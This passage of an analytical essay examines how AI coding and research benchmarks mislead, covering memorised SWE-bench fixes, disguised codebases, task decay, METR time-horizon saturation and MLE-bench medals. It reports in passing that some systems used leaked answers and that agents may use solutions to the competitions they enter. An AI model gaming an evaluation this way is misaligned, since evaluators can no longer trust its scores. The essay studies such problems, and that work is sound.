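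In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the lines of code just before a fix and asked them to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4 did so on 31.6%. But some fixes are very short. One replaces the number 1 with the variable name `right`, which a good programmer might work out from the surrounding code. The paper reports this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so there is no baseline from code that the models could not have seen.

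Text matching can also miss contamination. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model may remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

### Naming the faulty file

Liang and colleagues also gave models a bug report and the project's name, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. They compared SWE-bench Verified with three other sets of Python tasks. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

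| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports that don't mention a file path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Recent issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

(The paper's text gives a maximum of 53% for the other projects, slightly lower than its own chart.)

o3 scored 17 points lower on recent issues than on SWE-bench Verified issues from the same projects, which suggests that it remembered particular issues. Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards the projects in SWE-bench. This is less convincing for o3, which scored only 4 points higher on recent issues from those projects than on issues from other popular projects.

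The result of this comparison has other possible explanations. Experts screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, which makes the right file easier to guess. Recent issues may concern files that developers created or moved after the model's training ended. File names also help a model guess, since a time zone bug is probably in `timezone.py`. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that hiding the real path names reduced one model's accuracy at finding the faulty file from 62.3% to 42.0%. A correct guess is therefore weak evidence of memory, and only the differences between sets of tasks are informative.

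In a third test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. About 35% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's output matched the corrected version on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on recent issues from the same projects. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 8% and 6%. The faulty and corrected versions of a function share most of their text, so the models may have produced much of this overlap by recalling the project's old code. Claude models' output was closer to the corrected version than to the faulty one, but only by a few percentage points.

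None of these tests shows that an agent uses its memory when it can read the code. *RepoMirage* (2026) makes this objection and examines which files agents opened during the tasks. In 53.8% of the tasks that GPT-5 solved, it inspected only one file. This could mean that it already knew where to look, but it could also reflect the tasks themselves, since more than 80% require changes to only one file and many issue reports name that file.

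### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If remembering tasks from training raises a model's scores, the model should do worse on tasks created after its training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. SWE-rebench regularly collects new issues and fixes from GitHub to test models on such tasks, and SWE-bench Live takes the same approach.

AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led SWE-rebench's February 2026 results with 65.3% on 57 new tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% and the open model GLM-5 scored 62.8%. At about the same time, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. With 57 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the order of the leading models means little, but the 15-point gap between the two benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance.

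But models may score lower on new tasks because those tasks are harder. Chen and colleagues used the same harness to test GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified and on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than the model. It solved 46.8% of the old tasks and 17.3% of the new ones. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the 30-point difference, since the model lost only 11 points when Chen and colleagues disguised the old projects.

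New tasks have also been checked less. *VERSE* (2026) found that the official solutions to 4 of the 111 tasks in SWE-rebench's July 2026 release failed. That release covers five programming languages, while Andriushchenko (2026) describes a leaderboard set of 860 tasks, all in Python. A change in score between releases may therefore reflect a change in the tasks.

Wu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing tasks within one benchmark. Their method has two stages:

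1. They test whether a model was trained on a project by giving it the beginnings of distinctive snippets and counting how often it completes them exactly.
2. They check whether the accepted fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If so, they count the task as seen.

The method separated seen from unseen tasks well on three open models whose training data is public. That data contained 78.9% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

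The ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in October 2025 had success rates 5 to 12% lower, in relative terms, on unseen tasks than on the full set. The top entry's rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the largest drop was from 70.4% to 62.1%.

On tasks that take people one to four hours, every entry's solve rate was at least a fifth lower on unseen tasks than on all tasks. The drop is less serious than it sounds, because only 25 of these 42 tasks were unseen. One entry solved 16 of the 42 tasks and 7 of the 25 unseen ones, two or three fewer than it needed to match its overall rate. The ten entries also attempted largely the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

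The unseen tasks are mostly those whose fix somebody later removed or rewrote. Code that needs frequent rewriting may be harder to repair, which would make the effect of memory look larger than it is. But a model may also have read the missing fix in an older copy of the project or in its release notes, which would make the effect look smaller.

Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models depend less on memory, since the relative drop in score shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the best entry in 2025. Part of that decrease occurs because newer models start from higher scores, so losing the same number of points is a smaller relative drop. In absolute terms, GPT-4 lost 9.5 percentage points and GPT-5 lost 7.4.

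### Disguising a familiar project

Chen and colleagues tried to remove familiar cues without changing the task. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the fault while preserving its behavior. For example, Django's `QuerySet` class might become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the agent's commands back to the real names, and they still used the original tests to grade the agent's fix.

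| Model | Original project | Disguised project |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming hurt performance the most, while rewording the bug report made almost no difference. Agents also took many more actions on the disguised projects, and over 80% of the extra actions were spent navigating the code. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions on the original version and 217 on the disguised one, but submitted the same fix both times.

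Odd names could confuse even an agent that had never seen the project. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 new SWE-rebench tasks as well, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence because the model solved only 19 of those tasks. The same relative drop as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer solved tasks, and a drop that small could be masked by chance.

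Even if the whole drop is due to familiarity, it isn't all contamination, because the disguise keeps a model from using its general knowledge of Django as well as any memory of the fix. The drop measures how much of a score would disappear on an unfamiliar codebase, which is probably the more useful number for a company with private code.

### Comparing public tasks with private ones

Benchmark developers can also keep some tasks secret and check whether models do better on the published ones. SWE-bench Pro allows this comparison because its 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial codebases, according to Tessl. A lower score on the commercial code would not prove contamination, since that code may have worse documentation or rely on the company's own tools. A fair comparison would require taking tasks from the same source and choosing at random which ones to publish.

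OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers in this set than in SWE-bench Verified, and found no model that reproduced a complete fix from memory.

But a score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many faulty tasks. OpenAI's agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and tasks made easier by lenient tests accounted for only 4.1 percentage points of that. In most of the rest, the tests rejected valid work or required something the instructions left out. If an honest solution always failed on those tasks, no model could score above about 77%. Some models must have met unstated requirements, by guessing well, by following the project's conventions or from memory.

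### Memory makes a vague task look clear

OpenAI found a clear case of prior exposure in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, a Django task, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

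In the earlier example of the crashing export, the stronger agent stopped the crash 90% of the time but scored only 30%, because it had to guess which of three outputs the engineer chose. If it remembers that choice, it scores 90%. The task is just as vague as before, but judging by the score, the vagueness doesn't seem to matter.

Having seen the tasks before could distort the results of experiments that remove information from instructions. In *Ambig-SWE*, which used shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed able to find the right files without asking. When Liang and colleagues gave the same model full issues from SWE-bench Verified but no code, it named the right file for 71% of them. Some of its apparent skill at coping with missing information may therefore come from memory, which it wouldn't have of a private project.

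Having seen a fix doesn't always enable an agent to solve the task. None of the 15 systems that Gerek and colleagues examined returned the text "0-0-0", which the task didn't state, although that fix had also been public for years. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten leading entries failed, even though they had probably seen the fixes. On 16 of these tasks, the agents usually failed because they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

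### Training on the same kinds of task

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but HCAST's documentation describes the topic of each one. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that these descriptions are enough for a developer to raise its model's time horizon. In 2025, the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite has only 14 tasks in that range. Many tasks of about that length are machine-learning jobs or cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. A developer could buy or generate training data of those kinds without seeing a METR task.

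The post doesn't claim that any developer does this on purpose. It says that companies already train heavily on these subjects for commercial reasons, so the horizon may rise faster than ability in other work. It also suggests that the opposite may have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the two- to four-hour tasks. Most of the longer tasks were security contests, and Anthropic may have limited its training in that area for safety reasons.

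The post says that one or two more solved tasks would raise the horizon significantly. A rough calculation gives a sense of the size. Fourteen tasks between one and four hours is seven for each doubling of length. If tasks are spread evenly on that scale, each extra task solved moves the horizon by about a seventh of a doubling:

$$2^{1/7} \approx 1.10$$

Solving one more task raises the estimated time horizon by about 10%, and solving two more raises it by about 22%. These increases are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But training on a whole category of tasks could help a model solve many more at once, and solving seven more would double the horizon.

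Several people replied to the post, including METR staff. One employee, writing in a personal capacity, showed that other curves also produce an exponential trend, which answers the post's separate criticism of METR's formula. Someone who co-wrote METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons. Another commenter pointed to six years of earlier data and similar trends on other benchmarks.

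These replies make it unlikely that the long-run trend comes from 14 tasks. They don't settle whether training on particular categories has inflated recent time horizons, because other benchmarks may favour the same subjects. METR's larger suite reduces the influence of any single task but still covers mainly the same subjects. A better check would compare models on tasks that take humans the same time, in subjects developers have had less reason to train on.

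### Private and rotating tasks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences against contamination. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, such as engineering designs and financial models, which became 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Sun and colleagues published 150 of the tasks and kept 1,017 private, while 323 were still awaiting final checks. They plan to move private tasks into the public set periodically and retire old public ones.

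Anyone can download the prompts and input files for the published tasks in Agents Last Exam (ALE). The reference answers are on a separate page, *Request access to ALE reference (ground-truth) data*, where the organisers approve each request by hand and log who has access. Users must agree not to train models on the answers or share them.

The benchmark's difficulty doesn't come from secrecy. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026) reported that the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of the tasks.

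Holding back some tasks lets evaluators check for contamination later by seeing whether scores rise faster on the public tasks than on the private ones. With 150 public tasks and a success rate of 26%, a gap of less than about 8 points between the two sets could easily be due to chance, so this comparison can detect only a fairly large effect.

When a benchmark's tasks are private, outsiders have to trust the organisers to find faults in them. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks, tests and solutions. Private tasks also don't stay fully private, because an agent that runs on a commercial model sends them to the model developer's servers, and the organisers depend on the developer not to train on them.

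Changing the tasks makes results harder to compare over time. PYMNTS reported an average of 2.6% on the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, while the current paper reports less than 1%, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark version. Replacing tasks often also leaves less time to check them or measure how long people take to complete them.

None of these measures prevents training on similar tasks, and some make it easier. The automated process that supplies SWE-rebench with new tests has also produced a public set of more than 21,000 tasks, which the paper *SWE-rebench* recommends for training coding agents.

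## Tasks that go out of date

A benchmark task can lose its value even if no model has ever seen it. The slow-export task has a fixed target, a copy of one database and a human time of 80 minutes, and the world those came from keeps changing. Four kinds of change can make such a task obsolete, with different effects on an agent's score:

| What changes | In the export task | Effect on the score |
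|---|---|---|
| The software or websites the task depends on | The agent must install a package that its publisher has withdrawn. | Usually falls |
| The known methods | A new database library makes exports ten times faster after a one-line change. | Rises |
| The models | Every leading model passes every time. | Stays at the top, however much the models improve |
| The way people work | Engineers hand such jobs to an agent and spend their own time deciding which export to fix. | Stays the same, but the task covers less of the job |

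Of these four changes, only better methods reliably cause an old benchmark to overstate new models' abilities. Benchmark answers in the models' training data have the same effect.

### Broken environments

Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks used in several of the experiments above, comes with fixed copies of the software for each task. But many tasks also use the internet, which nobody can keep from changing. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes an early task to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its protections against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

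In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine depended on something external that had changed since release. Eight had too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as a request for one database language when the tests expected another. After the repairs, every task was solved at least once and most agents scored higher. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained the most, 12.1 percentage points.

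Ageing accounts for only part of that gain, since most of the 28 faults had other causes. The faults also had little effect on how the agents ranked. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958. Broken tasks therefore distort estimates of what agents can do much more than they distort comparisons between agents.

Tests on live websites go out of date faster, as OSWorld's broken browser tasks showed. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live web data. XLANG, which built the benchmark, checked the tasks in four rounds before release but still received reports of about 300 issues. For example, some shopping sites now block the agent as a bot.

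A drop in the score caused by a blocked website is not evidence that the model has become better or worse, although an agent sent to buy something would face the same obstacle.

Drift could also make a task easier, for example if a website redesign moves a hard-to-find setting to the front page. Designers are less likely to notice this, because people investigate surprising failures but rarely report tasks that agents pass. The evidence that drift lowers scores may therefore be somewhat one-sided.

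### Old competitions and new methods

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares agents with people who competed years earlier. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where teams build predictive models for a given dataset and the most accurate model wins. The agent receives the competition's description and data, trains a model and submits its predictions. The grading code then calculates where they would have ranked on the competition's final leaderboard.

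A high enough rank earns a medal. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, the top 10% get at least a bronze. In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a system that won medals in 76.0% of them (57 of 75) when given 48 hours for each.

The human scores on those leaderboards stay fixed while the tools change. In one of the competitions, from 2013, entrants had to detect right whale calls in sound recordings. An agent attempting it now can use software, hardware and pretrained neural networks that they didn't have. A medal means that the agent's predictions beat those of most entrants at the time, but the agent might not rank as high against people with the same tools.

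A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that entrants' scores follow a bell curve and the top 10% win medals, so the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If newer methods raise everyone's score by *d* standard deviations, the share of entrants who would pass the old cutoff is

$$\text{share} = 1 - \Phi(1.28 - d)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a point. The share rises from 10% to 22% when *d* is 0.5, to 39% when *d* is 1, and to 59% when *d* is 1.5, although nobody has become more skilful. On some leaderboards a tiny gain in accuracy would be enough. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code page lists three competitions in which the top score and the median score are almost the same.

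Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents often have newer technology than the entrants had, and that progress in algorithms may have made the older competitions easier. To allow for this, they rated each competition by how difficult an engineer would find it today. The ratings help readers separate easy competitions from hard ones, but they do not change the medal cutoffs.

The models won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled to win any in later ones. Newer methods could explain this, but Chan and colleagues note that the recent competitions are often harder. Memory of published solutions seems a less likely explanation for the models of that time, because GPT-4o's medal rate only fell from 8.5% to 8.4% when the researchers disguised the competition descriptions.

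*MLZero* (2025) repeats the objection that the human leaderboards often reflect older hardware and algorithms. Hardware alone may have little effect. When *ALE-Bench* (2025), which uses past programming contests, re-evaluated some old solutions on a newer judging system, the rankings barely changed. It still lists newer algorithms as an advantage for AI, even though its oldest contest dates only from 2021.

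In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, chosen so that people and agents had almost the same tools. No agent won a medal. Their own system beat 14% of the human entrants, compared with 47.6% on 15 older competitions from MLE-bench. The gap is consistent with old leaderboards being easy to beat, but the recent competitions also had large prizes and strong entrants. Many of those entrants used outside data, and the agents had only six hours.

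Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result in *CoMind*. They entered an agent in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running, and it ranked ahead of 92.6% of human competitors on average. All eight results would have earned medals by MLE-bench's thresholds, whereas the agent won medals in 36% of the competitions on MLE-bench. Some of the live competitions were small, with 51 and 67 teams, and the other teams still had time to improve. But the result makes it hard to argue that agents win medals only against people with outdated tools.

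The two studies disagree sharply, probably in part because CoMind could read code that other contestants had shared, as human entrants do. In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps. They extracted advice from the winning solutions to 148 competitions and gave it to an agent working on 12 others, leaving out any competition that one of the 12 could have influenced. The agent's normalised score rose by 123.9%. An agent that enters a 2013 competition today can draw on more than a decade of similar advice, which is an advantage even if the hardware makes no difference.

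The comparison also favours the human entrants in other ways. They often had weeks or months and could usually submit up to five scored attempts a day, while Chan and colleagues gave agents 24 hours and no score until the end. The test data usually differ as well, because Kaggle rarely publishes the original answers. When Kulibaba and colleagues submitted agents' predictions to Kaggle itself, AIDE with o1-preview won one medal in 15 competitions. It had won three medals on MLE-bench's versions of the same 15, but none in the competition where it won its Kaggle medal.

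None of these studies isolates the effect of newer methods. To do that, someone would have to have today's engineers enter the old competitions with today's tools, then reset the cutoffs from their scores. Without that, the rise from 17% to 76% is weak evidence of how agents would rank among people working now. It is still good evidence that agents have improved, since all of them faced the same cutoffs, although the later ones had newer tools and more time.

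### When the best models solve nearly everything

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models. Across 60 benchmarks, age strongly predicted saturation, and keeping the test questions private made little difference. Private questions may be harder to memorise, but models can still become good enough to answer them.

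No model can score above 100% on an ordinary benchmark, so saturation hides further progress. METR's time horizon has no maximum, but it becomes erratic when an agent solves most of the longest tasks, because the point where the agent's fitted curve crosses 50% then lies beyond all the data.

Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite are ten 16-hour tasks, that the estimate depends only on them, and that the curve has the same steepness as in the earlier example (*b* = 0.6). The estimated horizon is then as follows:

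| Tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 202 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No finite estimate |

One more success adds 10 hours to the estimated horizon in the middle of the range and 123 hours near the top. A single task with a faulty test could therefore more than double a strong model's estimated horizon or cut it by more than half. METR's real estimates have the same problem, but it is milder because they use the whole suite. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper bound of 60 hours.

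### Adding longer tasks

METR responded by revising its task suite in January 2026. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 existing tasks and gave 26 of them a new figure for how long they take a human. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The longer tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But these bounds don't account for errors in the human completion times, which became less certain. People had completed 6 of the 14 long tasks in the old suite under timed conditions, but only 5 of the 31 in the new one, so the human times are now estimated for a larger share of long tasks.

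The revision also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the time in which the horizon doubles fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon would grow 4.6-fold a year at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second:

$$2^{365/165} \approx 4.6 \qquad 2^{365/131} \approx 6.9$$

After METR added tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, even though the models had not changed. These revisions made the trend line steeper. METR also moved to new evaluation software but found that this explained relatively little of the difference. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

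The new doubling time is within the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the margin describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Both suites show rapid exponential growth, but the exact rate depends on which tasks happened to pass METR's quality checks.

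The larger suite didn't last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls it nearly saturated. On May 8, when it added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The 16 hours are a limit of the test, so a model that METR could not measure above that level may have had a much longer horizon. (Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks for their November results.)

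Human baselines take more hours to collect for longer tasks. The earlier million-dollar estimate, for 50 tasks of 32 hours, leaves out the cost of building the tasks and assumes only two attempts at each. If one attempt in three fails, getting two successes per task takes about 4,800 hours instead of 3,200.

These tasks wouldn't stay difficult for long. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would grow from 16 hours to 32 in a little over four months, and to about 110 in a year. Baselines for 50 tasks of 110 hours would take 11,000 hours, even if every attempt succeeded. The time needed for a fixed number of baselines grows as fast as the horizon, so METR will probably have to rely more on estimated times or find another kind of measurement.

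### Repairs and comparable scores

Repairing a benchmark makes its old scores harder to use. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because some were no longer available. OpenAI postponed repairs to MLE-bench until a second version so that existing results would remain comparable. The benchmark's list of known faults includes a competition in which one column of the data reveals the answer.

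The delay has caused problems on that leaderboard. Its highest score, 77.8%, comes from a system whose developers say it used leaked answers. The highest score without such a note is 61.3%. Jin and colleagues report that the leaderboard has since paused new submissions, partly because of concern that agents use solutions to the competitions they are entering.

A benchmark can change even if nobody revises it. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), Kaggle has permanently closed two of the MLE-bench competitions, and their official data are no longer available. Both are among the 22 competitions that OpenAI recommends to people who can't afford to run all 75.

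Terminal-Bench now treats its tasks like software that needs regular updates. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts. Users can tell from the version number whether they can keep old results. If the first digit changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old runs, and if the third changes, the old scores still stand.

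Revising a benchmark seems better than leaving known faults in place, but comparing scores from different versions can mislead. If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and the designers remove ten that every model solves, its score falls from 70% to 67% (60 out of 90), even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Work that people have handed over

The human results that agents are compared with on Kaggle can also change, because competitors can use agents themselves. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes a three-month competition in which his team finished 93rd out of more than 6,000. Agents wrote essentially all of his code, while he chose what to try next. For the winning entry in a March 2026 competition, described on NVIDIA's developer blog, a person guided agents through the experiments and combined 150 of 850 models.

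Two successful entrants don't show how most people compete, but METR found a similar change among software developers. Some declined to do tasks without AI when they expected AI to speed them up, and many now run several agents at once.

When people delegate the routine part of a job to agents, a benchmark of that part describes less of what they do, even though the agents' scores on it stay the same. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30 hours a week writing code and 10 deciding what to build and checking the result. With agents, the engineer spends 5 hours on coding and 35 on decisions and checks. A benchmark of well-specified coding tasks would then cover an eighth of the engineer's time, down from three quarters.

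The change also complicates new human baselines. If designers let people use agents, the human times get shorter, and so does every model's time horizon. Forbidding their use keeps the times comparable with older ones, but many engineers no longer work without agents.

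## Tests on open-ended work that experts must judge

A program can seldom check the work that engineers keep for themselves once agents write the code, such as deciding which export to fix. Several groups have tried to build repeatable tests of this work, mostly with people as judges. Agents still fall short on many of these tests, though they have improved quickly on some.

### Designing an evaluation

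Kinniment and colleagues included a few tasks of this kind in METR's report of 20 November 2026. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff score the design. The model has to make the decisions that the benchmark author made in the export example, starting with what is worth measuring.

METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) likewise reports that none was good enough for METR to use. But both add that METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar".

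It's unclear how a model can be above the bar if none of its designs are useful. Perhaps a design passes if a researcher would want to develop it further, even if they couldn't use it as it is. Faisal interprets the result in roughly this way and calls the newest models promising but not yet usable. Either way, the models have improved, but verbal grades can't show how much more they must improve before their designs are useful.

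A score of zero is also weaker evidence against a model when fewer designs are tested. If each design has a chance *p* of being useful, the chance that none of *n* designs is useful is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10 designs, a model whose ideas are useful 26% of the time would still score zero about once in 20 tries. With 30 designs, a model would score zero that often if its ideas were useful 9.5% of the time.

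A human comparison would help too. Researchers discard most of their own ideas, so a result of zero would be much more damning if METR's staff, given the same instructions and time, usually produced something they would use.

METR has only a handful of judgement tasks, and Faisal notes that this leaves little basis for forecasting progress on such work. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

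### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another of METR's tasks, models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. The task probably uses the dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. METR (2026) had used that dataset in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

Cooper and colleagues wanted to test reasoning about questions that have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one. Nobody can mark a model right or wrong on whether utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total welfare, is the correct moral theory. But people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether an argument against it is good, especially if they can see the text the argument replies to. For example, the objection that the theory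 breaks down when welfare is infinite is reasonable against a general statement of utilitarianism but nearly irrelevant to one that covers only finite cases.

Each item in the dataset has a short text that defends a position and a critique of that text. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales:

- *Centrality*: how much the point under attack matters to the position.
- *Strength*: how well the attack succeeds.
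- *Correctness*: whether the critique's claims are true.
- *Clarity*: how unambiguous it is after careful reading.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it is unrelated to criticising the text.

The experts also record whether the critique sticks to a single issue and give it an overall rating. A model rates the same critique, and the model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

One text contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9 and its correctness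 at 1. The experts gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

For the main score, Cooper and colleagues compare every pair of critiques of the same text:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong pairs}} |h_i - h_j|$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *h* is the expert's overall rating, and a pair is wrong if the model ranks it in the opposite order from the expert. Suppose the expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model swaps the first two. One of the three pairs is wrong, and the expert's ratings for that pair differ by 0.4, so the error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Swapping the best critique with the worst would increase the error more than swapping two of similar quality.

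Models that were stronger overall also scored better here, but letting a model reason at length before answering typically made no difference. That finding dates from the time of Claude Opus 4 and may not apply to current models.

The dataset has 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. Rating a short item took 5 to 15 minutes, so at 10 minutes each, the ratings would take about 243 hours of expert work. Emery Cooper made 946 of the ratings, and the published ranking of models measures agreement with Cooper's ratings. A model or person that reasons well but has different philosophical instincts from Cooper's would therefore lose points.

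A model could also do fairly well on this dataset by recognising who wrote each critique, without judging its quality. Language models wrote half of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong.

The test still doesn't measure how well a model handles ambiguity, because the rubric defines precisely what each score means. A model that does badly has judged quality poorly rather than misinterpreted a vague request.

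### Choosing what to study

METR's tests of new Claude models come closer to research projects, whose goals are often vague. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR also saw it occasionally misinterpret subtle instructions in difficult tasks.

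Benchmark authors normally choose the measure of success in advance, so a model with this weakness could still do well on nearly every benchmark in the earlier sections. But METR only briefly describes one model's behaviour on one task, and later models may do better.

When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR had access to the model for ten business days, which left experts little time to read long reports. It relied mainly on other evidence, including Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire about the model and an interview with an Anthropic employee.

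*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) introduces SnyderBench, which compares models' research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The benchmark is meant to separate choosing a research question from designing a study. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

This result fits the view that agents are strongest once someone has set the goal. There are textbooks on how to design a study, but few rules for deciding which questions a field most needs to answer. However, most working researchers would also fail to choose better questions than a leader in their field, so the result doesn't show that models choose badly by ordinary standards. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" already exceeds that of human experts. Whether models appear to have good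 taste evidently depends on how a test defines taste and whose taste it compares theirs with.

### The conduct of a research intern

Code can check some kinds of judgement if the task designer plants a right answer. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Act As a Real Researcher* with AARRI-Bench, a set of 82 tasks about the conduct expected of a junior researcher. The contributors, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, wrote the tasks by hand, drawing on their own difficulties with agents. They looked for things that people find easy and agents get wrong.

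In one task, the agent reviews a scientific manuscript and scores it on several criteria, including reproducibility. The accompanying data are fabricated, and every result ends in the same digit. The instructions call for a low score on any criterion with a serious problem but don't specify what to look for. Almost every system missed the repeated digits and reported smaller flaws instead. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed them when run in the Claude Code harness but not in the Hermes Agent harness.

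In another task, the agent must propose research directions without returning to any already rejected. Opus 4.7 in Hermes Agent twice submitted essentially the same rejected direction in different words. In a simpler harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, Opus 4.7 proposed only new ideas and passed.

The tasks fall into four categories. A test script marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the best of the 16 combinations of model and harness, Opus 4.7 in Mini-SWE-Agent, passed 56 of the 82 tasks, or 68.3%:

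| Category | What the agent needs | Passed by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A sense of the field, such as what a paper really contributes | 22 of 34 |
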